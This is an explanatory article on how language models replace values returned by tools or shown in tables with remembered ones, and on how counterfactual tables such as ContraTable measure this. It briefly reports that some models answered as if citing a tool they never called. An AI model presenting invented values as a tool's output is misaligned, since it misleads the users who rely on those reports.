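# When language models replace what a tool returned with what they remember: counterfactual tables and source faithfulness

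## How a tool's value can fail to reach the answer

A large language model learns many facts in training and can state them without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge because they are stored in its parameters, the numbers it uses to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For example, a model asked for the capital of France answers Paris without needing a database or document. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists speed as one advantage of this kind of memory, since the model can reply without querying an external database. The drawback, according to the survey, is that updating the memory requires retraining the whole model.

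Developers connect models to tools such as databases, search engines and calculators, which send text back into the model's input. This text, called the tool return, sometimes disagrees with what the model remembers. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) lists several reasons: either the tool or the model's memory may be out of date, the tool may return false information, or the model may pick the wrong tool, pass it the wrong arguments or misread what comes back.

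The answer can then go wrong in two ways. The model can override the tool, stating a remembered or invented value in place of the one the tool returned. It can also accept a wrong value from the tool when it had the right one in memory. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case of this second failure. The model had the correct value of an identifier in memory, but a web search returned a different one, and a code-writing sub-agent computed the final result from the wrong value.

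### One call, step by step

Suppose a company's database has a table of countries that lists Madrid as the capital of France. An employee asks the company's assistant for the capital of France. The assistant is a language model with one tool, a lookup that takes a country's name and returns its row.

OpenAI's guide *Function calling* divides such an exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the question and a description of the lookup. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names the lookup and gives France as its argument. The application runs the lookup. It then sends the row back to the model, together with the question and the call. Finally, the model writes its answer or makes another tool call.

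The model writes at only two of these points. At the earlier one, it may choose not to call a tool. OpenAI's default setting leaves that choice to the model, though a developer can force a call. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running models, stresses that the model cannot run a tool. It writes a request, which the developer's code has to execute before appending the result to the chat history, always as a string. In the guide's example, a function that reports the temperature in Paris returns only the two characters "22".

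OpenAI publishes the exact text that its gpt-oss models receive. A conversation is a series of messages, each starting with a marker and a header that names a role. When the model calls a tool, its message names the tool as the recipient and ends with a marker that stops generation. The application then adds a message under the tool's name and opens a new one for the model to complete. In the France example, the body of the tool's message would be a line such as "country: France, capital: Madrid". The input still contains the system message, the tool's description, the question and the reasoning the model wrote before its call.

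When the model begins its answer, the tool's value, Madrid, is a few lines earlier in the context as ordinary tokens. Its presence makes Madrid a likely next word, but training on a great deal of text about France makes Paris likely too. The format doesn't require the model to copy the returned value. According to the *Function calling* guide, the model will interpret the string "as needed".

Models differ in how their chat formats mark a tool's return. The gpt-oss format gives the return its own role, while a Qwen3 template shown in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* places it between two tags inside a user's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that the chat is still just a sequence of tokens either way. OpenAI ranks the roles for gpt-oss, with the tool at the bottom, but the ranking only settles whose instructions prevail when they conflict. It has no rule for a conflict between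 a returned value and a remembered one, as in the case of Madrid and Paris.

### Five causes of a wrong final value

At least five different faults can spoil the final value or what surrounds it, so if the employee reads "Paris" on the screen, the model did not necessarily override the table.

| Cause | In the France example |
|---|---|
| The model never called the tool | It answers Paris at once, and nobody fetched the row |
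| The value was not in the model's input | The lookup returns an error, or a table cut off before France, and the model fills the gap with Paris |
| The model saw the value and replaced it | The return contains Madrid and the answer is Paris |
| The model used the value but miscalculated | Asked how many letters the capital's name has, it reads Madrid and counts five |
| The model invented extra details | It answers "Madrid, as of March 2026", though the row has no date |

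Only seeing the value and replacing it is overriding. The distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ.

Models often skip tool calls that a task requires. In *ToolFailBench*, a test in which planted tool returns contradict what a model is likely to remember, Soni (2026) found that 19 models failed to make a needed call in 11.8 to 28.5 percent of tasks. Two other models made no clean calls on the tasks that needed one, yet several of their answers opened with "Per" and the name of the tool, followed by plausible values. For one of the two, the software that reads the calls may have been part of the problem. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that when the coordinating model had no thinking step, it often stopped at a plausible guess from memory and never called a tool to check it. In the fact-checking system *MERMAID* (2026), the OSS-20B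 and OSS-120B models relied heavily on memory and called tools sparingly, while LLaMA models tended to get stuck in repeated calls.

A tool's value can also fail to reach the answer because the model's call is malformed. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of letting a model make its call in *MemToC*, a benchmark of 542 factual questions with controlled tool returns. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 99.2 percent of episodes when the set-up named the tool and guided the arguments, but in only 32.8 percent when the model chose freely, because its arguments broke the tool's formal specification. Forcing the output to fit the specification restored the rate to 99.2 percent, so the low figure was due to malformed arguments rather than distrust of tools. Further training on examples of which source to prefer reached only 36.0 percent.

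Sometimes a model calls a tool correctly, but the returned value never reaches the model's input or is dropped from it before the model answers. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tested agents whose input kept only a recent window of the conversation, and asked them for five facts from earlier on. Without a memory mechanism, every run scored zero out of five, from the smallest model to the largest. Telling the model that its history was incomplete made no difference. Values in a long database table can be lost in the same way if the application passes only part of the table to the model.

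Explicit tool errors belong with the missing values because they give the model no value to override. When the tool reported that the service was unavailable, the four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) that Varlamov and colleagues tested withheld an answer in 73.9 to 99.5 percent of cases. On questions it could answer from memory, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct remembered answer more often after a permission error (35 percent) than after an error reporting that the service was unavailable (9 percent). A model that says Paris after an error message may still mislead the employee if it presents Paris as the table's entry.

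To establish that a model overrode a tool's value, a researcher needs a record in which the tool returned one value and the model answered with another. That record does not show where the substitute came from, and Soni does not claim to know whether a competing value comes from memorization, invention or something else. The model's closed-book answer, which it gives to the same question with no table, document or tool, can help identify the source. If the model answers Paris closed-book and Paris again after reading Madrid, memory is the likely source.

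A definition of conflict can also miss cases where a model overrides a tool's value with its memory. Cheng and colleagues define a tool-memory conflict as f(q) ≠ f(q; T), where f(q) is the model's answer to a query q on its own and f(q; T) is its answer with the set of tools T. The formula leaves out what the tool returned, so a model that answers Paris on its own and again after reading Madrid shows no conflict. Their procedure instructs the model to use only its tools and discards replies that disobey, but this also removes any overrides it detects from the count.

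Miscalculation is the fault most easily confused with overriding. Madrid has six letters and Paris has five, so the answer "five" could come from miscounting Madrid or correctly counting Paris. The same ambiguity affects some questions in ContraTable, a set of football tables with deliberately altered facts that Wang and Liu (2026) present in *The Table Says Otherwise*. These questions ask for an age worked out from a date of birth, or for a count or comparison over several rows. Checking whether the wrong answers match the real-world values would separate the intrusion of remembered facts from ordinary reasoning errors, but Wang and Liu leave this check to future work.

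A reply can also contain the right value but add invented details. Soni has a separate label for replies that add structured information absent from the return, such as a date or a status field. A program that only searches for "Madrid" would mark them correct. Soni's labels for tasks that need a tool cover skipped calls, ignored returns and invented details, but not values that never arrived or arithmetic errors.

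### Why anyone would want the answer Madrid

Wang and Liu argue against a model that overrides the table, even though overriding would give the company the true answer, Paris, instead of the false one, Madrid. A table's values may be private, local, recently updated or hypothetical, and they may differ from public knowledge on purpose, in simulation, what-if analysis, data cleaning or testing.

Private and recent data, such as a customer's new address or this morning's price, was never in the training text, so whatever the model remembers about it is either stale or a guess. With test data, a developer may shuffle the capitals so that a correct report can only have come from the database. Data cleaning is perhaps the most telling case, because the employee does want the truth in the end. To find the mistake, they first need to learn that the stored capital of France is Madrid. A model that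 silently answers Paris hides the error, and Madrid stays in the table for the next program to read.

These reasons concern the employee's request for the content of a particular table. They don't settle whether a model should defer to a plainly mistaken source, or what the model should say about its doubts.

### Reading and remembering look alike on real facts

Most tests of how well models answer questions about tables use real people, places and companies. If France's row lists Paris as the capital, a model can answer correctly from the row or from memory. A high score can therefore reflect both reading and recall, and how much memory contributes depends on the data.

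In some cases, what a model remembers contributes a good deal to its answers. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory over long contexts, tested three models on 1,604 questions without the case files the questions were about, then removed the 190 questions (11.8 percent) that at least two of the models answered correctly. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model tested beat chance on three fact-checking data sets when given only the claim. Models can also remember entire public tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 could write out all of Iris and Wine, two data sets long used to teach machine learning.

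On other data sets, models do poorly from memory alone. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) reports that every model fell to nearly random guessing on 500 questions based on Wikipedia tables when the tables were removed, although the models had probably seen Wikipedia in training. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about Mexican regulation was 16 to 36 percent closed-book and 97 to 100 percent with the evidence supplied.

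A closed-book run shows roughly how well a model could do on a whole test from memory alone. The score depends somewhat on the instructions. On another part of the Mexican questions, where no evidence was available, two of ten models scored 10.7 and 12.5 points higher when the prompt required an answer than when it allowed them to abstain. And when a model gets a question right both with and without the table, the run doesn't show whether it read the answer, remembered it, or both. To separate the two, a tester can make the table disagree with the model's memory, by changing Paris to Madrid, and see which word the model returns.

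### Pasted tables and called tools are different settings

Experiments of this kind supply values in two ways. Wang and Liu paste their tables into the prompt, and their models call no tool. Soni and Varlamov and colleagues deliver the values as tool returns. Pooling the findings needs an argument that this difference doesn't matter.

In the tool-use loops that OpenAI and Hugging Face document, the application adds every tool return to the model's input as tokens before the model writes its answer, so a returned row reaches the model as text, just as a pasted row does. Cheng and colleagues hold that the two differ in kind. They argue that text in the prompt shapes the model's processing from the start, while tool outputs "bypass the attention mechanism unless explicitly reintroduced". Attention is the part of a model through which each new token draws on earlier ones. The exception for reintroduced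 outputs removes most of the difference they claim, because the documented loops reintroduce every return.

The label on the text can still change how much weight the model gives it. Varlamov and colleagues presented the same values once as tool returns and once as retrieved passages. Two of the five models repeated a wrong value less often when it came as a passage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 35. The other three showed no detectable difference. The Llama model also followed correct values less often in a passage, by 12 points, so it seems to give passages less weight in general rather than judge errors better. The comparison covers small models and a single random seed, and even the passage version kept some of the wording of a tool-using agent. Still, it suggests that tests with plain text may understate how readily some models accept a tool's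 value. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different pair of labels. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and data set, models relied more on a claim attributed to a document than on one attributed to the user.

The settings also allow different kinds of error. A model does not have to fetch a table that is already in its prompt, and Wang and Liu always included the rows that held the answer. When a model answered wrongly in their experiment, it must have replaced the table's value with a remembered one, reasoned incorrectly or invented an answer. In a tool experiment, the model may also never call the tool, or the call may return nothing useful. Errors from tool experiments therefore need to be separated by cause before their rate is compared with the rate from pasted tables.

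## How a counterfactual table is made

Changing Paris to Madrid in France's row is a counterfactual edit, the deliberate replacement of a true value with a false one. The choice of false value matters because a poor one can cause wrong answers unrelated to memory. Researchers first used this method on ordinary passages of text, where they encountered most of the difficulties.

### From passages to tables

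Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated such edits for passages. Their program takes a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. If the answer is a person, place, organization, date or number, the program replaces every mention of it in the passage with a substitute, which becomes the correct answer to the unchanged question. In one of their examples, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917 in the edited passage, but a model asked whom the country fought in the First World War still answers Germany.

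They trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions from retrieved passages, then tested it only on questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. A version trained on questions from web searches rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, compared with up to 75 percent for a version trained on news questions.

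Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, made similar edits to tables. They used InfoTabS, a data set of 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles) with sentences about them. A model has to decide whether the table supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Gupta and colleagues swapped values between infoboxes that had the same field. For example, the album *Breakfast in America* lasts 46 minutes and the film *Bridesmaids* lasts 125, so after the swap the album's table lists 125 minutes. They also moved the sentence about the value, changing only the title in it. The claim that *Bridesmaids* runs for over three hours became a claim about the album, and it was still false. In other tables they swapped the titles and kept the values unchanged.

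Because each sentence moves with its value, the right verdict stays the same, and a model can reach it without reading the table. The wording of sentences that people write for such data sets often reveals the verdict. For example, negations tend to appear in sentences that contradict the table. Three annotators therefore edited a further set of tables by hand so that the right verdict flipped. On the standard test set, a model based on RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 72 percent with the original tables, 70 percent when the verdict stayed the same, and 44 percent when it flipped.

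Memory may account for only part of that fall. To separate its effect from that of wording, Gupta and colleagues trained another model on the sentences alone. In 11.8 percent of test pairs, the full model judged the sentence correctly against the original table and wrongly against the edited one, while the sentence-only model was wrong about the original. Wording doesn't explain these errors, and they attribute them to knowledge from the model's earlier training. In another 33.1 percent, the full model made the same error but the sentence-only model was right about the original, so either wording or memory could have caused it. Some of the apparent errors may also come from wrong labels, since the annotators' verdicts on the edited test tables were about 87 percent accurate when they checked each other's work.

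Replacing words in a passage can also make it incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "London" replaces "Washington, D.C.", so London becomes the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. Xie and colleagues argue that models may easily detect and disregard such passages. If so, earlier experiments overstated how strongly models rely on their memory.

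To solve this, they had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question closed-book and had it write background text supporting its answer. They then chose a different answer and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and home to a royal palace and the seat of government. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed each model its own background text and dropped the question if the model now answered differently. On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, models changed their answers in 2.3 to 16.6 percent of cases.

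Most models followed the coherent false passages. Xie and colleagues measured this with the memorization ratio, the share of remembered answers among all answers that give either the remembered or the false value. When eight models were given only two false passages as evidence, the ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent.

Models may not accept a false table cell as readily as a false passage, because a cell comes without supporting prose. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared a bare statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it. The passage raised the share of answers that followed the text in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Repetition alone had a strong effect in one model family, Pythia. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, Pythia models of every size followed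 it in 85 to 97 percent of cases.

Tables avoid much of the incoherence that Xie and colleagues describe, such as a sentence that names a new capital but still mentions the Washington Monument in the next clause. Gupta and colleagues point out that the rows of an infobox are independent of one another, linguistically and otherwise, so changing one doesn't make another inconsistent. Databases, however, have related columns and linked tables, and an edit has to keep them consistent.

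### ContraTable's two databases

Wang and Liu built ContraTable from a relational database, a set of tables linked by shared identifiers. The data come from Transfermarkt, a football website, and cover more than 37,000 players, 400 clubs, 80,000 games and 99,000 transfers. ContraTable focuses on transfers from 2023 to 2025 and the players, clubs and games connected with them. Football is a suitable subject because models have probably learned many facts about countries, clubs and players, and the records are detailed enough for questions that span several tables.

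Wang and Liu kept one version of the database as it was and edited the other. In the country table they changed capitals, continents and confederations (the regional bodies that govern football). In the club table they changed each club's country, domestic competition and stadium. In the player table they changed citizenship, birth information, preferred foot and height.

Values from a fixed set, such as capitals, were replaced through one-to-one chain swaps, in which a second value replaces the first, a third replaces the second, and so on. The swaps form a permutation π of the values with π(v) ≠ v for every value v, so every value changes and no two values get the same replacement. Numbers and dates were changed by small amounts that kept them valid.

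Fields that depend on each other, such as a country's name and its code, changed together. The identifiers that link the tables stayed the same, and so did the records of transfers and game events. A question can therefore require the same lookups in both versions but have different answers.

To write the questions, Wang and Liu first decided which attributes and links each one should use. GPT-5.5 drafted the wording, which they revised by hand. The questions fall into three levels, and Wang and Liu give an example of each:

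| Level | Questions | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-table lookup | 61 | Reading one row, sometimes with a simple calculation such as an age | What capital city is listed for a given country? |
| Multi-table lookup | 79 | Following links between tables (a join) from a named player, club or event | What capital city is listed for a given player's citizenship country? |
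| Multi-table temporal reasoning | 74 | Working out which rows matter by filtering, ordering, counting or comparing | On a given date, was a player's club country on the same continent as the player's citizenship country? |

A program that doesn't use a language model computes the correct answer from each version of the database and retrieves the supporting rows. This gives 214 matched pairs, or 428 questions. The model under test receives each question with extracts from the relevant tables, which also contain distractor rows. The prompt includes instructions to use only these tables and to explain the answer briefly.

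The model isn't told which version of the table it has. If the prompt included a warning that some values were false, the test would measure how well the model responds to that warning. An employee querying a company database would normally give no such warning.

### Rotating four capitals

For example, in a table of four countries and their capitals, each capital moves up one row, and the top one moves to the bottom.

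| Country | Capital in the original version | Capital in the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Madrid |
| Spain | Madrid | Rome |
| Italy | Rome | Berlin |
| Germany | Berlin | Paris |

A second table, the same in both versions, lists players and their citizenship. Its row for Kylian Mbappé has France.

The lookup question is "What capital city is listed for France?" The model has to find France's row and read the capital. The correct answer is Paris for the original table and Madrid for the edited one.

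The join question is "What capital city is listed for Kylian Mbappé's citizenship country?" The model has to find France in the player table and then look up France in the country table. The correct answers are again Paris and Madrid. This question is easier to answer from memory, because once the model has found France, it can supply Paris without consulting the second table. It may even skip both tables if it also remembers Mbappé's citizenship.

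If the model wrongly answers Rome or Berlin to the edited version, that suggests it read the wrong row. Paris suggests memory, but the rotation has put Paris in Germany's row, so the model could also give it by misreading the table. A model that picked wrong rows at random would give Paris, Rome and Berlin about equally often, so a clear excess of Paris would point to memory. Alternatively, the tester can leave out Germany's row so that Paris no longer appears in the table.

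Rotation doesn't change the answer to every question. Both versions contain the same four capitals, so each has one capital beginning with M. The answer to a comparison can also stay the same. If a designer replaces Europe with Asia throughout a column, Asia with Africa, and so on, two countries that shared a continent before the edit still share one afterwards. To change the answer to whether a player's club country and citizenship country are on the same continent, the designer would have to make a further edit, such as giving the club a new country.

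### Keeping the false value consistent and believable

An edit has to agree with the rest of the data. If a country's name changes from France to Spain but its code remains FR, the table contains evidence for both countries, so an answer based on the old value is not clearly a failure to use the table. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that leftover values like this could matter a lot. GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 8.9 percent when it was given two false passages, but 65.4 percent when one passage was false and the other supported its remembered answer.

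One-to-one replacement also helps keep the table consistent. If France and Spain both had Madrid as their capital, the question "Which country's capital is Madrid?" would have two correct answers. Clues within names are harder to remove. For example, Real Madrid still has a Spanish city in its name after its country is changed to Germany.

The false value should be of the same type as the true one. Longpre and colleagues broke this rule on purpose, for instance by replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as the guardian of heaven's gates. Human graders found that only 16 percent of such substitutes fitted their sentences grammatically, compared with 84 percent of same-type substitutes. When a name replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions similar to its training data. In a database, a value of the wrong type can also break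 the program that computes the correct answers, for example when it must calculate an age from the word "Rome".

Broad types such as "place" still allow implausible substitutions. Germany and Taiwan are both places, so one can replace the other, but Taiwan is an unlikely enemy for the United States in 1917. A chain swap within a column avoids this mismatch because, for example, each capital is replaced by another capital.

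A value of the right type can still be absurd. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error in documents for 1,294 questions. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Miami became Fort Lauderdale, the fictitious Marisole or Miameme.

The more extreme an altered value was, the less often models adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, in adults with agitation. The original document gave 30 milligrams. With no document, GPT-4o answered 20. When the document was altered to give 45, GPT-4o answered 45, but when it was altered to give 300, GPT-4o answered 20 again.

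Suppose that a table gave France's capital as Miameme and the model answered Paris. The model would have overridden the table, but a careful clerk might also think the entry was a mistake. An edit this absurd mainly tests whether a model rejects values that look wrong. That suited Wu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models can resist false documents. But the result would not show whether the model also overrides a customer's new address, which looks as plausible as the old one.

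An edit can also be too small. If a player's height changes from 180 to 181 centimeters and the model answers 180, it may have remembered the old height, misread a digit or rounded. A change to 192 centimeters would be harder to confuse with 180 and still believable for a footballer.

Small changes may also leave the answer unchanged. If a player's date of birth moves from March 10 to March 17 of the same year, the year of birth stays the same, and the player's age differs on only seven days of the year. Wang and Liu say only that the date shifts are small and valid, so some of ContraTable's questions about years and ages may have the same correct answer in both versions of the table.

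### Checking what the model knew and what else changed

An edit creates a conflict only if the model remembers a value that differs from the edited one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking for each fact without any false statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book. These models also gave almost no remembered authors when the prompt contained a false one, but this is not evidence of faithfulness to the text, because they had nothing to replace the false author with. Capitals are a safer choice, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew 85 percent or more of them.

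The filter Longpre and colleagues applied doesn't show that a model knows the value, since the model may have read the correct answer in the original passage. Closed-book questions, which Xie and colleagues used, are a better check, but they have to be repeated for every model. On PopQA, ChatGPT answered 44.6 percent of questions correctly and 44.4 percent wrongly, and said it didn't know the rest.

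Xie and colleagues kept the models' wrong answers and had ChatGPT write passages contradicting them, so some of these passages were true. A table whose true values have been replaced with false ones needs different treatment. For example, if a table lists Madrid instead of Paris as the capital of France, a model that wrongly remembers Lyon may answer Lyon. Counting only answers of Paris would miss this override.

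Wang and Liu chose attributes that models are likely to recall, but they have not yet run a closed-book test, which they plan for later work. Without it, how strongly each question's table conflicts with the model's memory is uncertain. For example, a model can probably recall the capital of France but may not recall which foot a reserve defender prefers.

An edit should change a fact the model has memorized, but such edits are also easier to recognize as errors. If a table lists Madrid as the capital of France, a model that has reliably memorized Paris has good evidence that the entry is wrong. A changed height for a little-known player is harder to recognize as an error, but it may not conflict with anything the model has memorized. No single kind of edit avoids this problem, but a test that includes capitals, stadiums and birth dates can show whether a model's behavior depends on how obvious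 the error is.

The original version serves as a control, because a model that fails on both versions may simply find the question too hard. A fair comparison also needs the same wording for both versions, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording can greatly change the result. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never favored the remembered capital when the prompt asked a question, but it did so in 95 percent of cases when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". ContraTable uses the same template for both questions in a pair, but its program fills in the names separately for each version, so a tester should check that both questions concern the same player, club or country.

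An edit can change a model's answers even when it contradicts nothing. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter. The model had answered these questions correctly before the change, but afterward it gave neither name at least 15 percent of the time. Strict matching of names accounted for some of these cases. In others, the model picked an unrelated phrase or made up an answer.

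A tester can look for similar disturbances in a table by asking about values the edit did not change, such as a column of populations in the four-country example. If the model reports France's population correctly from the original table but not from the edited one, the new capitals have disrupted its reading more generally, and some of the wrong capitals it gives may not have come from memory.

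## What counterfactual tables show, and how to score them

Once a model has answered the same questions from the original table and the edited one, a tester can score its answers in two ways. Wang and Liu use the counterfactual gap, which is the accuracy on the original data minus the accuracy on the edited data, for matched questions. The memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced for edited passages, depends only on the answers to the edited version:

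M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

In this formula, p_o is the share of answers that give the original value, and p_s is the share that give the edited value. The ratio is 0 if the model never gives the original value, and 1 if it sometimes gives the original value but never the edited one.

### Scoring 100 invented pairs

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about an original table and the matching 100 about an edited one. The model gets 90 right on the original and 75 on the edited table. Of the 25 wrong answers on the edited table, 12 give the original value, such as Paris where the edited table lists Madrid. The other 13 give a third value, such as Rome.

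The gap is 90 − 75 = 15 points. The ratio is 12/(12 + 75) = 12/87, or about 14 percent. The two numbers are close in this example, but they measure different things. Let p_x be the share of answers to the edited version that give a third value, and let e be the error rate on the original version. Accuracy is then 1 − e on the original version and 1 − p_o − p_x on the edited one, so

gap = (1 − e) − (1 − p_o − p_x) = p_o + (p_x − e)

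With the numbers above, the gap is 12 + (13 − 10) = 15 points. Answers with the original value contribute 12 points. The other 3 come from the difference between the 13 third values the model gave on the edited version and the 10 errors it made in total on the original. An edit that only confused the model would therefore also widen the gap, even if the model never gave a remembered value.

Either score can also be zero when the other is not. If all 25 wrong answers had been third values, the ratio would be 0 but the gap would still be 15 points. If the model had got only 75 of the original questions right, the gap would be 0 but the ratio would still be 14 percent. The gap is also a net figure, so 15 points could mean that 15 pairs went from right to wrong, or that 25 did while 10 went from wrong to right.

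The ratio depends on which questions the tester counts. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, count only those it answers correctly with no passage, to measure whether a model updates an answer it has memorized. Suppose the model in the example can give 60 of the 100 original values from memory, and that on these 60 questions it gives the original value 12 times, the edited value 45 times and a third value 3 times. Counting only these questions makes the ratio 12/57, or 21 percent, although the model's answers are the same as before. Comparing ratios from tests that filter their questions differently therefore makes little sense.

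*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gives a reason to repeat the closed-book check for every model. The study uses ConflictQA, which stores a "memory answer" for each question, but those answers came from GPT-4's memory when the data set was new.

Testers also have to decide what counts as giving a value. Zhou and colleagues accept any answer that contains it. By that rule, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gave the substituted answer to 59.0 percent of questions and the original answer to 32.1 percent, for a ratio of 35.2 percent. Only 6.2 percent of its answers matched the substituted one exactly. The looser rule seems fairer to a model that writes in full sentences, but it can count one answer twice. The sentence "The table lists Madrid, although the capital of France is Paris" contains both values, so a program would add it to both p_o and p_s, even though the model reported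 the table correctly. Answers that contain both values need their own category.

### ContraTable's results

Wang and Liu gave ContraTable's 214 pairs to ten models. Two are commercial (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini), and the other eight are open models that a company can run on its own computers. The prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table below shows the number of correct answers on the original and edited versions, calculated from the published percentages, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

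| Model | Single-table lookup (61 pairs) | Multi-table lookup (79 pairs) | Temporal reasoning (74 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 → 61 (−1.64) | 75 → 70 (6.33) | 70 → 66 (5.41) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 61 → 61 (0) | 75 → 67 (10.13) | 57 → 43 (18.92) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 → 59 (1.64) | 71 → 55 (20.25) | 49 → 41 (10.81) |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 59 → 60 (−1.64) | 73 → 57 (20.25) | 44 → 33 (14.86) |
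| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 56 → 53 (4.92) | 59 → 34 (31.65) | 34 → 25 (12.16) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 → 42 (19.67) | 62 → 28 (43.04) | 30 → 23 (9.46) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49 → 40 (14.75) | 50 → 27 (29.11) | 32 → 26 (8.11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45 → 35 (16.39) | 24 → 13 (13.92) | 22 → 21 (1.35) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 28 → 21 (11.48) | 8 → 6 (2.53) | 21 → 17 (5.41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 1 (16.39) | 0 → 1 (−1.27) | 0 → 0 (0) |

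The four strongest models read a single false cell almost perfectly. GPT-5.4-Mini got all 61 lookups right on both versions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite missed only one, on the original version. Wang and Liu traced this error to an ambiguous question. The model found the right cell but answered no because it took the question to be about whether the literal word "confederation" appeared there.

In seven of the ten models, the gap was larger for lookup questions that join tables than for those that use a single table. It rose from 0 to 10.13 points for GPT-5.4-Mini, from 1.64 to 20.25 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 4.92 to 31.65 for Gemma-4-E2B-it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 62 of the multi-table questions correctly from the original tables but only 28 from the edited ones.

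Wang and Liu's results only weakly support their conclusion that the gap keeps growing from multi-table lookup to temporal reasoning. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only model whose gap rises at both steps, reaching 18.92 points on the temporal questions. For six of the ten models, the gap is largest on multi-table lookup and then shrinks on the temporal questions, falling by half for Qwen3.5-9B.

They attribute the exceptions to a floor effect. A model that gets few questions right on the original version has few correct answers to lose, so its gap stays small however badly it follows the table. For example, Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning answered 11 of the 214 original questions correctly and 2 of the edited ones, an overall gap of 4.2 percentage points. The instruction-tuned version answered 146 and 93, a gap of 24.8 points. The untuned model could hardly answer the questions at all, so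 its smaller gap is not evidence that it was more faithful to the tables.

A floor effect doesn't fully explain the difference between tasks, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's net loss was 55 percent of its original score on multi-table lookup but only 23 percent on temporal reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the losses were 23 and 16 percent. Something about the temporal questions may reduce the conflict. Some ask for a yes or no, which a model can guess, and some may depend mainly on transfer records, which Wang and Liu left unedited. For others, the edit may not have changed the answer.

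The effect of model size on faithfulness also varies by task. On multi-table lookup, the gap falls from 29.11 points in the small Qwen model to 20.25 in the large one, and from 31.65 to 20.25 between the two Gemma models. On temporal reasoning, the gap grows with size by about 3 points in both families. Earlier studies that used passages also disagree with each other about size. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorization ratio rose with size when they trained T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to give up a memorized answer.

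### How certain the gaps are

GPT-5.4-Mini's largest gap amounts to 14 questions. It answered 57 of the 74 temporal questions correctly from the original tables and 43 from the edited ones. A simple 95 percent interval treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of questions:

0.189 ± 1.96 × √(0.770 × 0.230/74 + 0.581 × 0.419/74) = 0.189 ± 0.148

The data are therefore compatible with a gap of about 4 to 34 points. Analyzing the results as pairs could narrow this range. If 14 pairs went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the interval would run from about 10 to 28 points. Wang and Liu report only totals for each version, so their results don't show how many pairs changed in each direction.

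The same simple interval for GPT-5.4-Mini on multi-table lookup runs from about 1 to 19 points. Its gap grows by 8.8 points between the two levels, but the interval for that growth runs from about −9 to 26, so the data don't establish the claimed trend even for the one model that fits it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multi-table lookup, the interval is about 29 to 57 points, so the edits almost certainly hurt its performance.

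Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's drop from 70 to 66 correct answers on temporal questions is inconclusive, because the interval for the drop runs from about −3 to 14 points, which includes zero. Even if exactly four pairs went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the evidence would be weak, because four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight.

Nine of the ten models did worse on the edited version of the multi-table questions, and nine did worse on the edited version of the temporal ones. That agreement is more convincing than any single gap. But the models all answered the same questions about one edited database, which Wang and Liu generated with a single random seed. If that seed produced unusually confusing edits, all ten models would do worse. Testing the models on databases edited with other seeds would show how much the gaps vary.

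### What besides memory could cause the drop

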